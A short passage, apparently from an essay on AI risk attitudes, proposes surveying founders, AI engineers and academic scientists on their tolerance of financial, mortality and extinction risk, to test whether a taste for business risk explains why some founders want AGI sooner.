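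Researchers could separate the two by putting the same questions to founders, AI engineers and academic scientists. A hypothetical coin toss over lifetime income would measure γ. Researchers could also ask for the highest chance of immediate death that people would accept to double their own lifespan, and the highest chance of human extinction they would accept to double everyone's. Each person would also estimate the actual chance that AI causes extinction. If founders accepted more risk with money but gave the same answers as scientists about death and extinction, a taste for business risk would not explain why some founders want AGI sooner.
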